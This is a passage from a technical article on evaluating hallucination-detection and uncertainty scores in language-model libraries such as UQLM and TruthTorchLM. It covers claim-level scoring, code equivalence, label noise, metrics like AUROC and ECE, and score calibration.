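| Exact match | 0.60 | 74 | 37 | 0.655 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 61 | 32 | 0.640 |

Semantic negentropy did best, but the thresholds explain part of the difference. Exact match accepted answers with as few as four matching samples, while semantic negentropy required all six responses to be in one group.

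The NLI model did more than find identical strings. Six identical responses have a cosine score of 1 and pass that threshold, so at most 32 of the right answers came with six identical responses. Semantic negentropy accepted 35 right answers, so in at least three cases the NLI model must have grouped texts that weren't identical. They may have been the same number in different formats, as intended, or different numbers that it wrongly treated as equivalent.

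Weighting by token probability made little difference in the multiple-choice demonstration, where F1 was 0.870 for the counted version and 0.863 for the weighted one. Single-letter answers are an easy case, though, because they don't vary in phrasing or length, the main reasons the two versions disagree.

*SINdex* (2025) argues that NLI models miss some aspects of meaning and take a lot of computation when used to group answers. It instead groups answers by their embeddings, using hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. The paper reports better hallucination detection than with earlier methods. The approach depends on an embedding model that separates different facts and on a suitable threshold for merging. With UQLM's default embeddings, merging answers with a cosine similarity above 0.7 would put "30" and "36" in the same group.

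*SINdex* also introduces its own inconsistency score, so its overall improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping. To measure that effect in UQLM, a user can keep `use_best` set to false throughout, generate and save the answers once, and pass them to the `score` method twice with different values of `nli_model_name`. The answers and their correctness labels then stay the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the NLI model.

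## Scoring long answers and generated code

TruthTorchLM and UQLM split a long answer into claims and score each one, because a single score can hide serious errors. If a biography of thirty claims gets a confidence score of 0.9, a reader can't tell whether every claim is fairly reliable or whether 27 are certain and three are invented. A biography with 27 true claims and three false ones also can't be labelled simply right or wrong.

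### Splitting an answer into claims

Both libraries prompt a language model to list the claims in a text. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "He was born in 1967" should become "Andrew Shue was born in 1967". TruthTorchLM can also force the output into a fixed format so that the program can read it reliably. UQLM can instead split the text into sentences by rules, without a model call. Since version 0.5.9, released in April 2026, UQLM users can also supply their own prompt for extracting claims.

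Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) describe and test UQLM's long-text scorers in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that only one misrepresented the response and 13 needed context to be understood. The model had missed three other claims.

The number of claims still depends on the prompt. An example in the prompt splits one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three of these are that he was the Command Module Pilot, the pilot for Apollo 11, and the pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If he had not been the pilot, one mistake would count as three wrong claims.

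### Claim checks in TruthTorchLM

TruthTorchLM's `long_form_generation_with_truth_value` generates an answer, splits it into claims and passes each one to one or more claim check methods. Some of these are wrappers that apply short-answer truth methods to claims. Yaldiz and colleagues say the library has three wrappers. Their example uses QuestionAnswerGeneration, which turns a claim into a question so that the short-answer methods can be applied. If the wrapper uses both Confidence and LARS, each claim gets two truth values.

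The wording of a question affects whether it can expose an error. A sample biography in their paper wrongly has Andrew Shue playing Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club*, a role that Emilio Estevez played. The question "Who played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club*?" could expose the error. But "Which character did Andrew Shue play in *The Breakfast Club*?" presupposes that he was in the film, and a model might confidently name the same character every time.

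Other claim checks score claims directly, without using a truth method. One is AnswerClaimEntailment, whose name and settings suggest that it generates questions about a claim, collects answers and checks whether they entail the claim, but Yaldiz and colleagues don't give a formula. Their example sets three questions per claim and two answers per question, so a biography with thirty claims would require 180 answers.

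### Four families of scorers in UQLM

UQLM's long-text scorers, added in version 0.5.0, need only text. Let $s$ be a claim from the original response and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the sampled responses. **Claim-response** scorers compare the claim with each whole sample:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, s).$$

Here $\eta$ is a measure of agreement computed from the NLI model's probabilities of entailment, $p_e$, and contradiction, $p_c$. The three options differ most when a sample doesn't mention the claim. Suppose the NLI model then gives 0.05 for entailment, 0.05 for contradiction and 0.90 for neutral:

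| Measure | Formula | Score for an unmentioned claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | $p_e$ | 0.05 |
| Non-contradiction | $1 - p_c$ | 0.95 |
| Contrasted entailment | $p_e / (p_e + p_c)$ | 0.50 |

**Matched-unit** scorers split the samples too, and compare the claim only with the closest claim $s'$ in each sample:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{s' \in y_j} \eta(s', s).$$

This avoids running the NLI model on long texts but requires many more comparisons. With 25 claims per response and ten samples, each prompt requires $10 \times 25 \times 25 = 6{,}250$ comparisons. Bouchard and colleagues considered that too much computation and tested the method only on sentences.

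**Question-based** scorers have a language model write a question that the claim answers. The original model then answers this question several times, and UQLM uses its short-answer methods to measure how much the answers agree. TruthTorchLM's wrappers work similarly.

**Graph-based** scorers collect the distinct claims from all the responses and link each claim to the responses that entail it. Claims that appear in many responses are more central and score higher. Closeness centrality, for example, divides the smallest possible sum of distances from a claim to everything else in the graph by the actual sum. Suppose claim A appears in all three responses and claim B in only one. A is one step from each response and two from B, a total of 5, which is the minimum, so it scores 1. B is one step from its own response, two from A and three from each of the other responses, a total of 9, so it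 scores $5/9 = 0.56$. Scoring B by the fraction of responses that contain it would give 0.33.

The NLI model can't process very long responses, so version 0.5.2 added the EntailmentClassifier class, which prompts a language model to classify entailment instead. According to CVS Health, it works with the claim-response and graph-based scorers. This option is expensive because each claim-sample pair takes one call, so 25 claims and ten samples would take 250 calls.

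### Labels from Google and from Wikipedia

Evaluating any of these scores requires deciding which claims are true. TruthTorchLM uses SAFE, which searches Google. UQLM follows the FactScore procedure, in which a language model compares each claim with the Wikipedia article about the subject. UQLM's grading prompt requires a "No" for any claim that goes beyond the article, even if it is true.

A correct detail from a newspaper interview could therefore count as true under SAFE and false under FactScore. FactScore's labels may make sampling-based methods look more accurate than they are. These methods tend to give obscure details low scores because few samples mention them. If the article FactScore checks against also omits a correct detail, the method gets credit for flagging it as an error. SAFE avoids this problem, but its labels depend on Google's search results, so repeating an evaluation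 later may give different labels.

### What a pooled AUROC measures

Yaldiz and colleagues gave both models the same 50 prompts. GPT-4o-mini produced 1,290 claims, about 26 per biography, and LLaMA-3-8B produced 1,764, about 35 per biography. They pooled each model's claims and calculated a single AUROC over all of them.

Biographies with more claims carry more weight in the results. The two models' results are also based on different claims, so the higher AUROC of verbalised confidence with GPT-4o-mini doesn't show that the method works better with that model. Its true and false claims may have been easier to tell apart.

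LLaMA-3-8B's additional claims also add less information than the same number of independent claims would, because claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation within a biography were 0.1, the 1,764 claims would be equivalent to about 400 independent ones, and the 1,290 to about 370, by the usual formula for clustered samples.

An AUROC pooled across biographies mainly compares claims about different people. With 50 biographies of similar length and accuracy, only about 2% of the pairs of right and wrong claims come from the same text. Suppose a biography of a famous person has nine right claims and one wrong, and a biography of an obscure person has two right and eight wrong. A method that scores every claim in the first text 0.9 and every claim in the second 0.3 has a pooled AUROC of 0.85, although it can't tell right claims from wrong ones within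 either text.

A user who wants to find errors within a text should also calculate AUROC for each biography and average the results. Biographies without both right and wrong claims have to be left out.

### The 2026 study of long answers

Bouchard and colleagues used 500 biography prompts and 400 new prompts on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Llama-4-Maverick each produced an original response and ten samples. Gemini-2.5-Flash extracted the claims and graded them against Wikipedia. The evaluation excluded statements of opinion.

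For each family of scorers, the table shows the range across the five models, using the family's best scorer for each model. The numbers of additional model calls are calculated from the scorers' formulas, assuming 25 claims in five sentences and either one question per claim or two per sentence.

| Family | Additional calls per prompt | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
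| Claim-response | 11 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph-based | 31 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Questions from claims | 176 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentence-response | 10 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Matched sentences | 10 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Questions from sentences | 65 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

Graph-based scorers ranked first among the claim-level families in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset, according to the published table (the text implies seven). But their lead over claim-response scorers was always below 0.01, and they needed about three times as many calls and NLI comparisons. Claim-response entailment is therefore the sensible default, as Bouchard and colleagues recommend. Five samples are usually enough, since using more raised its AUROC by less than 0.01.

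Entailment beat the other two claim-response measures in all ten combinations. It is the only one that counts a claim's absence from a sampled response as strong evidence against the claim, so its better results suggest that details a model includes only once are often invented. Scoring matched sentences by non-contradiction was close to chance on science and geography, at 0.48 to 0.50. This is probably because the formula takes the maximum over a sample's sentences. Nearly every sample contains an unrelated sentence that doesn't contradict the claim, so the maximum is almost always high.

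Generating questions from claims performed worst, even though it required the most computation. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, including comedian and writer, so different answers don't indicate an error. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" instead reveals the answer.

The same weakness may have affected TruthTorchLM's long-text results, where verbalised confidence came first with both models, but in the UQLM study it did worse than claim-response entailment. If Yaldiz and colleagues ran their sampling methods through a question-generating wrapper, as their code example does, unsuitable questions could have lowered those methods' scores. The two studies also used different labels and prompts, so this is only a possible explanation.

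Sentences were harder to score than claims. A sentence contained about five claims, and one false claim can make the whole sentence wrong. In biographies written by Gemini-2.5-Flash, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences were.

To score a whole response, Bouchard and colleagues averaged its claim scores and measured how well the result correlated with the share of its claims that were correct. For biographies, claim-response entailment gave correlations of 0.56 to 0.73. BERTScore, which compared whole responses without splitting them into claims, reached 0.54 to 0.67, so it can be good enough for ranking biographies, though it can't locate the errors. Length-normalised probability reached only 0.03 for both Gemini models. Scoring each response by its lowest claim score instead of the mean reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

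The grading seems fairly robust, since GPT-4o's grades matched Gemini-2.5-Flash's on 89% to 92% of the claims GPT-4o regraded. The responses were short for a study of long texts, which is a more serious limitation. Biographies averaged 80 to 96 words and the other answers 132 to 156, so the results may not apply to reports of several pages.

### The fix to non-contradiction

UQLM 0.5.8, released on 30 March 2026, corrected the non-contradiction calculation in the long-text scorers. CVS Health's release notes don't describe the error or how much the scores changed. Long-text non-contradiction scores from versions 0.5.0 to 0.5.7 are worth recalculating.

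The study dates from February 2026, so the error may have affected its non-contradiction results. For claims in biographies, the average gap between the claim-response non-contradiction score and the actual accuracy was unusually large with Llama-4-Maverick, at 0.61, compared with 0.16 to 0.27 with the other four models. It is unknown whether the error caused this. The recommendation to use entailment seems safe, because the release notes mention no error in that score.

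### Removing doubtful claims

With `response_refinement=True`, UQLM can also remove the claims that score below a threshold and have a language model write a new answer from the rest. The method comes from *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024), which reports a better balance between factuality and informativeness than with ordinary generation.

For biographies written by Gemini-2.5-Flash, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, 72 were right before filtering, and about 45 of the 50 that remained were right, so the filter removed about 27 true claims along with 23 false ones. Losing those true claims may be acceptable in a medical leaflet, but not in a summary that has to be complete.

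The right threshold depends on the scorer. PageRank, one of the graph-based scorers, gives scores that add up to 1 across all claims and responses. With 75 distinct claims and ten responses, the average score is about 0.01, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove almost everything. With the same claim-level scorer, a threshold chosen on one dataset also worked well on others, lowering the F1 score by at most 0.028.

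Bouchard and colleagues warn that a refined answer sounds more confident, so readers may trust its remaining errors more. UQLM returns the original response alongside the refined one and marks each claim as kept or removed. An application can therefore highlight doubtful claims instead of deleting them.

### Functional equivalence for code

Generated code needs a different comparison. Consider three Python expressions meant to add the whole numbers from 1 to $n$:

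- A: `n*(n+1)//2`
- B: `sum(range(1, n+1))`
- C: `sum(range(1, n))`

A and B always give the same result, although they look different. C looks almost identical to B but leaves out the last number. Text similarity would group B with C rather than with A, and an NLI model trained on ordinary sentences has little basis for judging which two are equivalent.

UQLM's CodeGenUQ class, added in version 0.6.0 in May 2026, instead prompts a language model to judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. The functional equivalence rate works like exact match, but counts the samples that the model labels as equivalent to the original.

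If the original program is B and the five samples are A, A, B, B and C, a good judge gives a rate of 0.8. Functional entropy groups all six programs by what they do and applies the same formula as counted semantic entropy. Functional-sets confidence uses only the number of groups. CodeGenUQ also includes the scorers based on token probabilities and self-assessment.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested these scorers on 1,055 Python, 386 Java and 270 SQL problems with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Gemini 2.5 models. Each model wrote one original program and ten samples. Tests decided whether the Python and Java programs were correct, and SQL queries had to return the same output as a reference query. Gemini-2.5-Flash judged equivalence. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models:

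| Language | Functional entropy | Grouping by NLI | Minimum top-K token negentropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.83–0.86 | 0.50–0.53, with one result of 0.74 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Java | 0.63–0.70 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.53–0.69 |
| SQL | 0.67–0.84 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.62–0.71 | 0.65–0.82 |

Grouping by NLI failed because the NLI model put all eleven programs in one group for over 80% of the Python and SQL problems. Non-contradiction, which forms no groups, still reached about 0.70 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL.

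One of the three functional scorers came first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The advantage is clear for Python but not for Java, where some leads in AUROC were as small as 0.003 and the standard error, with 386 problems, is about 0.03. Weighting the groups by token probability generally didn't help, and with GPT-4o on SQL it lowered the AUROC from 0.775 to 0.624.

A high AUROC doesn't make a weak model useful. Functional sets confidence reached an AUROC of 0.842 for GPT-4o-mini on SQL, but only 21% of the model's queries were correct. Bouchard and colleagues recommend choosing a better model in such cases.

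The judge rarely grouped programs that behaved differently. When Bouchard and colleagues ran the grouped programs, between 93% and 97% of the groups were consistent. The judge more often separated programs that did the same thing, which makes the model look less certain than it is. This error affected 10% to 18% of the Python responses and possibly as many as 45% of the SQL responses. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered AUROC by up to 0.07, while the cheaper Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed it by no more than 0.02.

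With five samples, AUROC was usually within 0.02 of its value with ten. The equivalence rate then needs five judge calls per problem, and functional entropy needs at most 15. If sampling is impractical, minimum top-K token negentropy is the best of the scores that need only one program.

Another way to compare programs is to run them. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) groups programs that give identical outputs on a set of test inputs. This needs no judge, but two programs that differ only on an untested input end up in the same group. In the example above, testing only $n = 0$ would not separate B from C, because both return 0. Bouchard and colleagues prefer running the code when good tests and a safe environment are available. Otherwise, they recommend functional entropy, for instance when a query needs a private database.

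## Judging correctness, computing metrics and calibrating scores

Correctness judges make mistakes, whether they compare strings or use a language model. A wrong label changes a method's measured performance even though the method's scores stay the same.

Suppose six answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first, second and fourth are right. There are nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right answer scores higher in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.889. If the second answer paraphrases the reference and a strict string comparison marks it wrong, the right answer scores higher in only six of eight pairs, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. If a lenient judge instead accepts the third answer, which is wrong, the AUROC rises to 1.

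### How the libraries label short answers

TruthTorchLM can label answers by exact match, by the overlap measures ROUGE and BLEU, or with a language model as the judge. ROUGE-L, a common variant of ROUGE, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer $a$ words and the reference $b$ words, the usual score is

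$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{a+b}.$$

A threshold then turns the score into a label. One TriviaQA question asks which monarch reigned while David Lloyd George was British Prime Minister, and the reference answer is "King George V". With that single reference, three possible answers get these labels:

| Answer | Truth | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.3 | Label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
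| George V | right | wrong | 0.80 | right | right |
| King George VI | wrong | wrong | 0.67 | right | right |
| He served during the reign of King George V of the United Kingdom | right | wrong | 0.375 | right | wrong |

Both thresholds accept the answer that names the wrong king. With a one-word reference such as "Seven", the formula becomes $2/(a+1)$, so a threshold of 0.3 rejects every answer of six or more words and a threshold of 0.5 rejects every answer of four or more. BLEU suits short answers even less. In its usual form, it counts matching runs of one to four words, and an answer without a matching run of four scores zero.

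The model judge avoids these problems by comparing meanings. Yaldiz and colleagues describe a prompt that contains the question, the generated answer and the reference, and the judge replies with a 0 or a 1. On the package page for version 0.1.19, they use GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both calibration and evaluation, but they give neither the judge's prompt nor the thresholds for ROUGE and BLEU. Users can look for them in the code of the installed evaluator class, which Python's `inspect.getsource` returns.

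UQLM users can supply their own grading function or use the library's LLMGrader class. According to CVS Health's *uqlm.utils.grader.LLMGrader*, the class takes lists of prompts, responses and reference answers and returns true or false for each response. The user chooses the language model and its temperature. A temperature of 0 is sensible because it makes the labels more repeatable.

Labelling every answer as correct or incorrect leaves refusals without a category of their own. If a model answers "I don't know" all six times it is sampled, a consistency method gives it the highest possible score, while the judge will probably mark it wrong. A few dozen such cases can noticeably lower the method's AUROC, although an application could easily recognise refusals and handle them separately. Evaluators therefore need to decide whether to count refusals as errors or exclude them, and to apply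 the same rule to every library.

### Random and systematic label errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, separate label errors that are unrelated to a method's scores from errors that have a cause in common with the scores. The unrelated kind pulls every AUROC towards 0.5. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong answers among those labelled right, and $\delta$ the share of right answers among those labelled wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the scores within both the truly right and the truly wrong answers, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes

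$$0.5 + (1 - \varepsilon - \delta)(A - 0.5).$$

With 5% errors in each group, an AUROC of 0.80 drops to 0.77 and one of 0.70 drops to 0.68, so the better method still ranks first. Santilli and colleagues call this estimate noisy but unbiased. That is true of the ranking, but the AUROC values are too low.

Errors with a shared cause are worse, because they can raise one method's AUROC and lower another's. Collecting more questions doesn't help, since the same distortion affects them too.

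### When a model grades its own answers

Tuning the weights of UQLM's ensemble requires labelled answers. Before version 0.4.0, the default grader was a hallucination detection model from Vectara. CVS Health replaced it in November 2025 because it had become gated, meaning users need permission to download it. The new default is LLMGrader, run with the same language model that generated the answers, and the release notes up to version 0.6.0 list no further change.

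Grading an answer against a reference is easier than judging it without one. If a model is asked how many symphonies Sibelius wrote and answers "Eight" when the reference is "Seven", the grader only has to detect that the two differ. Errors are more likely with a less clear-cut answer, such as "Seven, or eight with *Kullervo*", an early choral work that some people count as a symphony. The grader then has to decide whether this is close enough to the reference, and it may rely on the same learned information that produced the answer.

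An invented example shows the effect on tuning. Of 100 answers, 60 are right. When the model judges its own answers without a reference, it approves all 60 right ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so its judgement has an AUROC of 0.75. The grader then mistakenly labels ten wrong answers as right:

| Answers mislabelled as right | Measured AUROC of the self-judgement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.750 |
| Five that the model had approved and five that it had rejected | 0.714 |
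| Ten that the model had approved | 0.833 |

In the last row, the model's self-judgement looks much better than it is because the grader made the same mistakes. UQLM's default ensemble includes such a self-judgement, so tuning on these labels would give it too much weight. The tuned ensemble would then seem to have improved if it were tested on labels from the same grader.

Santilli and colleagues warn about this risk but expect it to be limited because good judges make few errors. Using a different model as the grader avoids most of the risk, and a reliable string comparison is better still when the answers are plain numbers.

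The same concern applies to some of TruthTorchLM's published results. Yaldiz and colleagues do not name the judge in their experiments. If it was GPT-4o-mini, as in their code examples, that model graded its own answers in half the comparison. P(True) and verbalised confidence would have been most likely to benefit, since both rely on the model's assessment of its own answer.

### How string matching changes the rankings

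*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two sets of labels for the same answers. One set comes from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, and the other from GPT-4o-mini, which sorts answers into correct, incorrect and refused. Refusals count as hallucinations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. Each model generated one answer at a temperature of 0.1 for grading and ten samples at 1.0 for the uncertainty methods. The table shows the AUROC on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no example answers:

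| Method | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |

Effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations occupies, comes first with both models under ROUGE-L, but semantic entropy comes first with both under the judge. Someone choosing a method from the ROUGE-L columns would pick effective rank, which needs access to the model's internals and performs worse under the judge.

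The paper's abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. That figure is the fall in perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584, divided by the lower number. The drop is 31% when calculated the usual way, relative to the starting value. Replacing ROUGE-L labels with the judge's can also raise AUROC. On TriviaQA with Llama, it rose from 0.769 to 0.832 for semantic entropy and from 0.733 to 0.789 for perplexity.

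To find out which labels were better, three people rated each of 200 Mistral answers from NQ-Open. Both automatic methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. One passage in the paper describes the opposite pattern, with high precision and many missed errors, but the published figures don't support it. The 200 answers were chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so both error rates are probably higher than on ordinary answers.

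ROUGE-L's main fault in this test was therefore rejecting correct answers, and answer length explains much of this. With Mistral, answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. Several uncertainty methods also depend on length. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A long correct answer then gets both a poor confidence score and a "wrong" label because of its length, and the evaluation wrongly credits the method with detecting an error.

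In another experiment, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers up to four times raised an AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetitions added no information.

Santilli and colleagues found the same problem in a broader comparison of seven ways to label answers, which covered eight uncertainty methods, four datasets and four language models. Four people rated each of 450 answers. The two labelling methods that agreed best with their ratings were a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. The ranking of the uncertainty methods was also more stable under these two methods than under most string and embedding measures.

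Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may have inflated the ranking of sequence probability in the 2023 LM-Polygraph paper. That paper used ROUGE-L, which, like sequence probability, penalises extra words.

The two studies differ on how well answer length predicts correctness when the labels are good. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, length was competitive with purpose-built methods under string matching but ranked last under the model judges. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it remained useful under the judge. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of the ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the difference, since wrong answers could really be longer in one setting and not in another. Answer length is easy to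 include as a baseline, and a method that can't beat it doesn't justify generating ten samples per question.

### Choosing thresholds for ROUGE and other measures

Much of ROUGE-L's error comes from its fixed threshold of 0.3, which discards some of the useful information in the word overlap. When *The Illusion of Progress* used five automatic measures to rank answers without a threshold, ROUGE agreed best with the judge's labels, with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. BERTScore reached 0.769 and 0.730, and BLEU 0.624 and 0.682.

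There is no standard threshold. Santilli and colleagues list earlier papers that used 0.5 for ROUGE-L and others that tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. *The Illusion of Progress* attributes its threshold of 0.3 to the Oxford group's 2024 work on semantic entropy, but according to Santilli and colleagues, that group applied 0.3 to a different measure, the SQuAD F1 score, which ignores word order. The best threshold also varied between datasets and with answer length, so a value that works for one model may fail for another that writes longer answers.

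Santilli and colleagues had the most success among the string measures with ROUGE-L recall, which divides the number of matching words by the length of the reference alone. A threshold of 1 requires the answer to contain every word of the reference in the right order but doesn't penalize extra words. The long sentence about King George V would pass and "King George VI" would fail. But "George V" would also fail, and "King George V or King George VI" would pass, so a model could improve its results by listing several guesses.

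Example answers in the prompt can also reduce the problem. For effective rank with Llama, the gap between average AUROC under ROUGE-L and under the judge shrank from 0.127 without examples to 0.029 with five. The examples made the answers' format closer to that of the references. With Mistral, the gap remained large for several methods, so a good judge is still needed.

However, Santilli and colleagues suggest that the style or vocabulary of an answer might affect both a model judge and a verbalised confidence score. This would bias the evaluation towards verbalised confidence, just as ROUGE-L favours methods linked to length. They recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

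### Metrics with and without a threshold

TruthTorchLM 0.1.19 can report AUROC, AUPRC, AUARC, PRR, accuracy, F1, precision and recall. UQLM can plot scorers ranked by AUROC or AUPRC, and its demonstration notebooks report precision, recall and F1.

The six answers from the beginning of this section show how much one changed label affects each kind of metric. The threshold, where there is one, is 0.6:

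| Metric | Correct labels | Second answer mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.889 | 0.750 |
| PRR | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| AUARC | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| F1, with right answers as the positive class | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of the accepted answers | 0.75 | 0.50 |

AUARC is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, the same curve that PRR compares with random and perfect rejection. AUARC doesn't include that comparison, so it mostly reflects the model's accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate, random scores give an expected AUARC of 0.9, so the metric can compare methods on one set of answers but not across models. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, has a similar weakness because its value for random scores equals the share of answers in the positive class.

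PRR removes this baseline. TruthTorchLM's attention-based method has a PRR of −0.024 on GSM8K, which is nominally worse than random rejection, but a value so close to zero may just be noise on 1,000 questions.

F1 depends on the threshold and on which class counts as positive. At a threshold of 0.6, the method accepts four of the six answers, three of them right, and has an F1 of 0.86. If hallucinations are the positive class instead, the same decisions give 0.80, because the method flags two of the three wrong answers and no right ones. A rule that accepts everything has an F1 of

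$$\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

for a model with accuracy $a$. That is 0.67 at 50% accuracy and 0.95 at 90%. Tuning the threshold on the test answers also makes F1 look better than it is, which is why the threshold needs its own set of questions.

Some TruthTorchLM methods produce raw truth values that never rise above zero, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject every answer. To compare the F1 of two methods, users need to know which threshold the installed version applies to each.

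The word "accuracy" can also mean two things. In TruthTorchLM it is the share of answers that the method correctly accepts or rejects at a given threshold, which is five out of six, or 0.83, in this example. Accuracy after filtering is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 0.75. A team deciding whether to deploy a system usually wants the second figure together with the share of answers that remain. Raising the threshold to 0.8 brings accuracy after filtering to 1.0 in this example but discards four of the six answers.

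### Turning scores into probabilities

TruthTorchLM, by Yaldiz and colleagues, offers isotonic regression, min-max scaling and other calibration techniques. In version 0.3.0 of UQLM, CVS Health added a ScoreCalibrator class that uses either isotonic regression or Platt scaling.

**Min-max scaling** maps the lowest score in a set to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

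Min-max scaling doesn't need labels, and it preserves the ranking of the answers. The result isn't a probability, because the formula doesn't use any information about which answers were right. A new score outside the original range falls below 0 or above 1, and clipping it to those limits can create ties.

**Platt scaling** fits a logistic curve to labelled answers:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \beta)}}.$$

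The order stays the same as long as $\alpha$ is positive. If wrong answers tended to have higher scores in the calibration set, $\alpha$ would be negative and the order would flip.

**Isotonic regression** finds the best-fitting values that never decrease as the raw score rises. Where the labels conflict with the order of the scores, it groups neighbouring answers and assigns each the average of the group's labels. It can therefore give two answers the same value, but it never reverses their order.

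For the six answers, the methods give these results (the Platt column is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, and a library's version may differ slightly):

| Raw score | Label | Min-max | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | right | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | right | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | wrong | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
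| 0.2 | wrong | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Min-max and Platt scaling leave the AUROC at 0.889. Isotonic regression raises it to 0.944 because it turns the one misordered pair into a tie. This gain appears only because the test uses the same answers as the fitting. On new answers, giving 0.6 and 0.7 the same score can just as easily remove a correct distinction. The TruthTorchLM example code runs calibration and evaluation on 1,000 TriviaQA questions each, so users who adapt it should check that the two sets don't overlap.

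The isotonic column also shows the effect of too little data. Two right answers out of two are too few to conclude that every answer scoring above 0.8 is right. Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so it is safer for a small set, while isotonic regression can follow an irregular relationship if there are many labelled answers.

Calibration has an especially large effect on scores with few possible values. In CVS Health's demonstration with mathematics problems, only 35 of the 59 answers with a semantic negentropy of 1.0 were correct. A method calibrated on similar answers would turn that 1.0 into about 0.59. Users would then be less likely to mistake the score for certainty, though the ranking of answers would barely change.

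LM-Polygraph has min-max scaling too, with the sign reversed because its raw scores measure uncertainty. It also has quantile scaling, which replaces a score with its percentile rank. An answer rated more confident than 80% of the calibration answers gets about 0.8, whether the model is right 95% or 20% of the time. This score is useful for picking the least confident tenth of answers for review, but it doesn't estimate the chance that an answer is right.

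UQLM's `evaluate_calibration` function reports several measures of how well the adjusted scores match the labels. The best known, expected calibration error (ECE), divides the scores into ranges and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into range $b$. With one range below 0.5 and one above, the raw scores of the six answers have an ECE of 0.10. The four high scores average 0.75 and three of the four answers are right, so the whole error comes from the two low ones.

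A low ECE doesn't show that a method separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A method that gives all six answers a score of 0.5 has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The problem shows up in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the label, so lower is better. It is 0.25 for the constant scores and 0.15 for the original ones.

Calibrated scores also reflect the judge's mistakes, since the curve predicts the judge's verdict rather than whether the answer is correct. The scores hold only for questions similar to those used to fit the curve. If a model is right 80% of the time on quiz questions and 40% on questions about a company's products, a curve fitted to the quiz questions will probably give scores that are too high for the product questions.

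### Comparing one method across libraries

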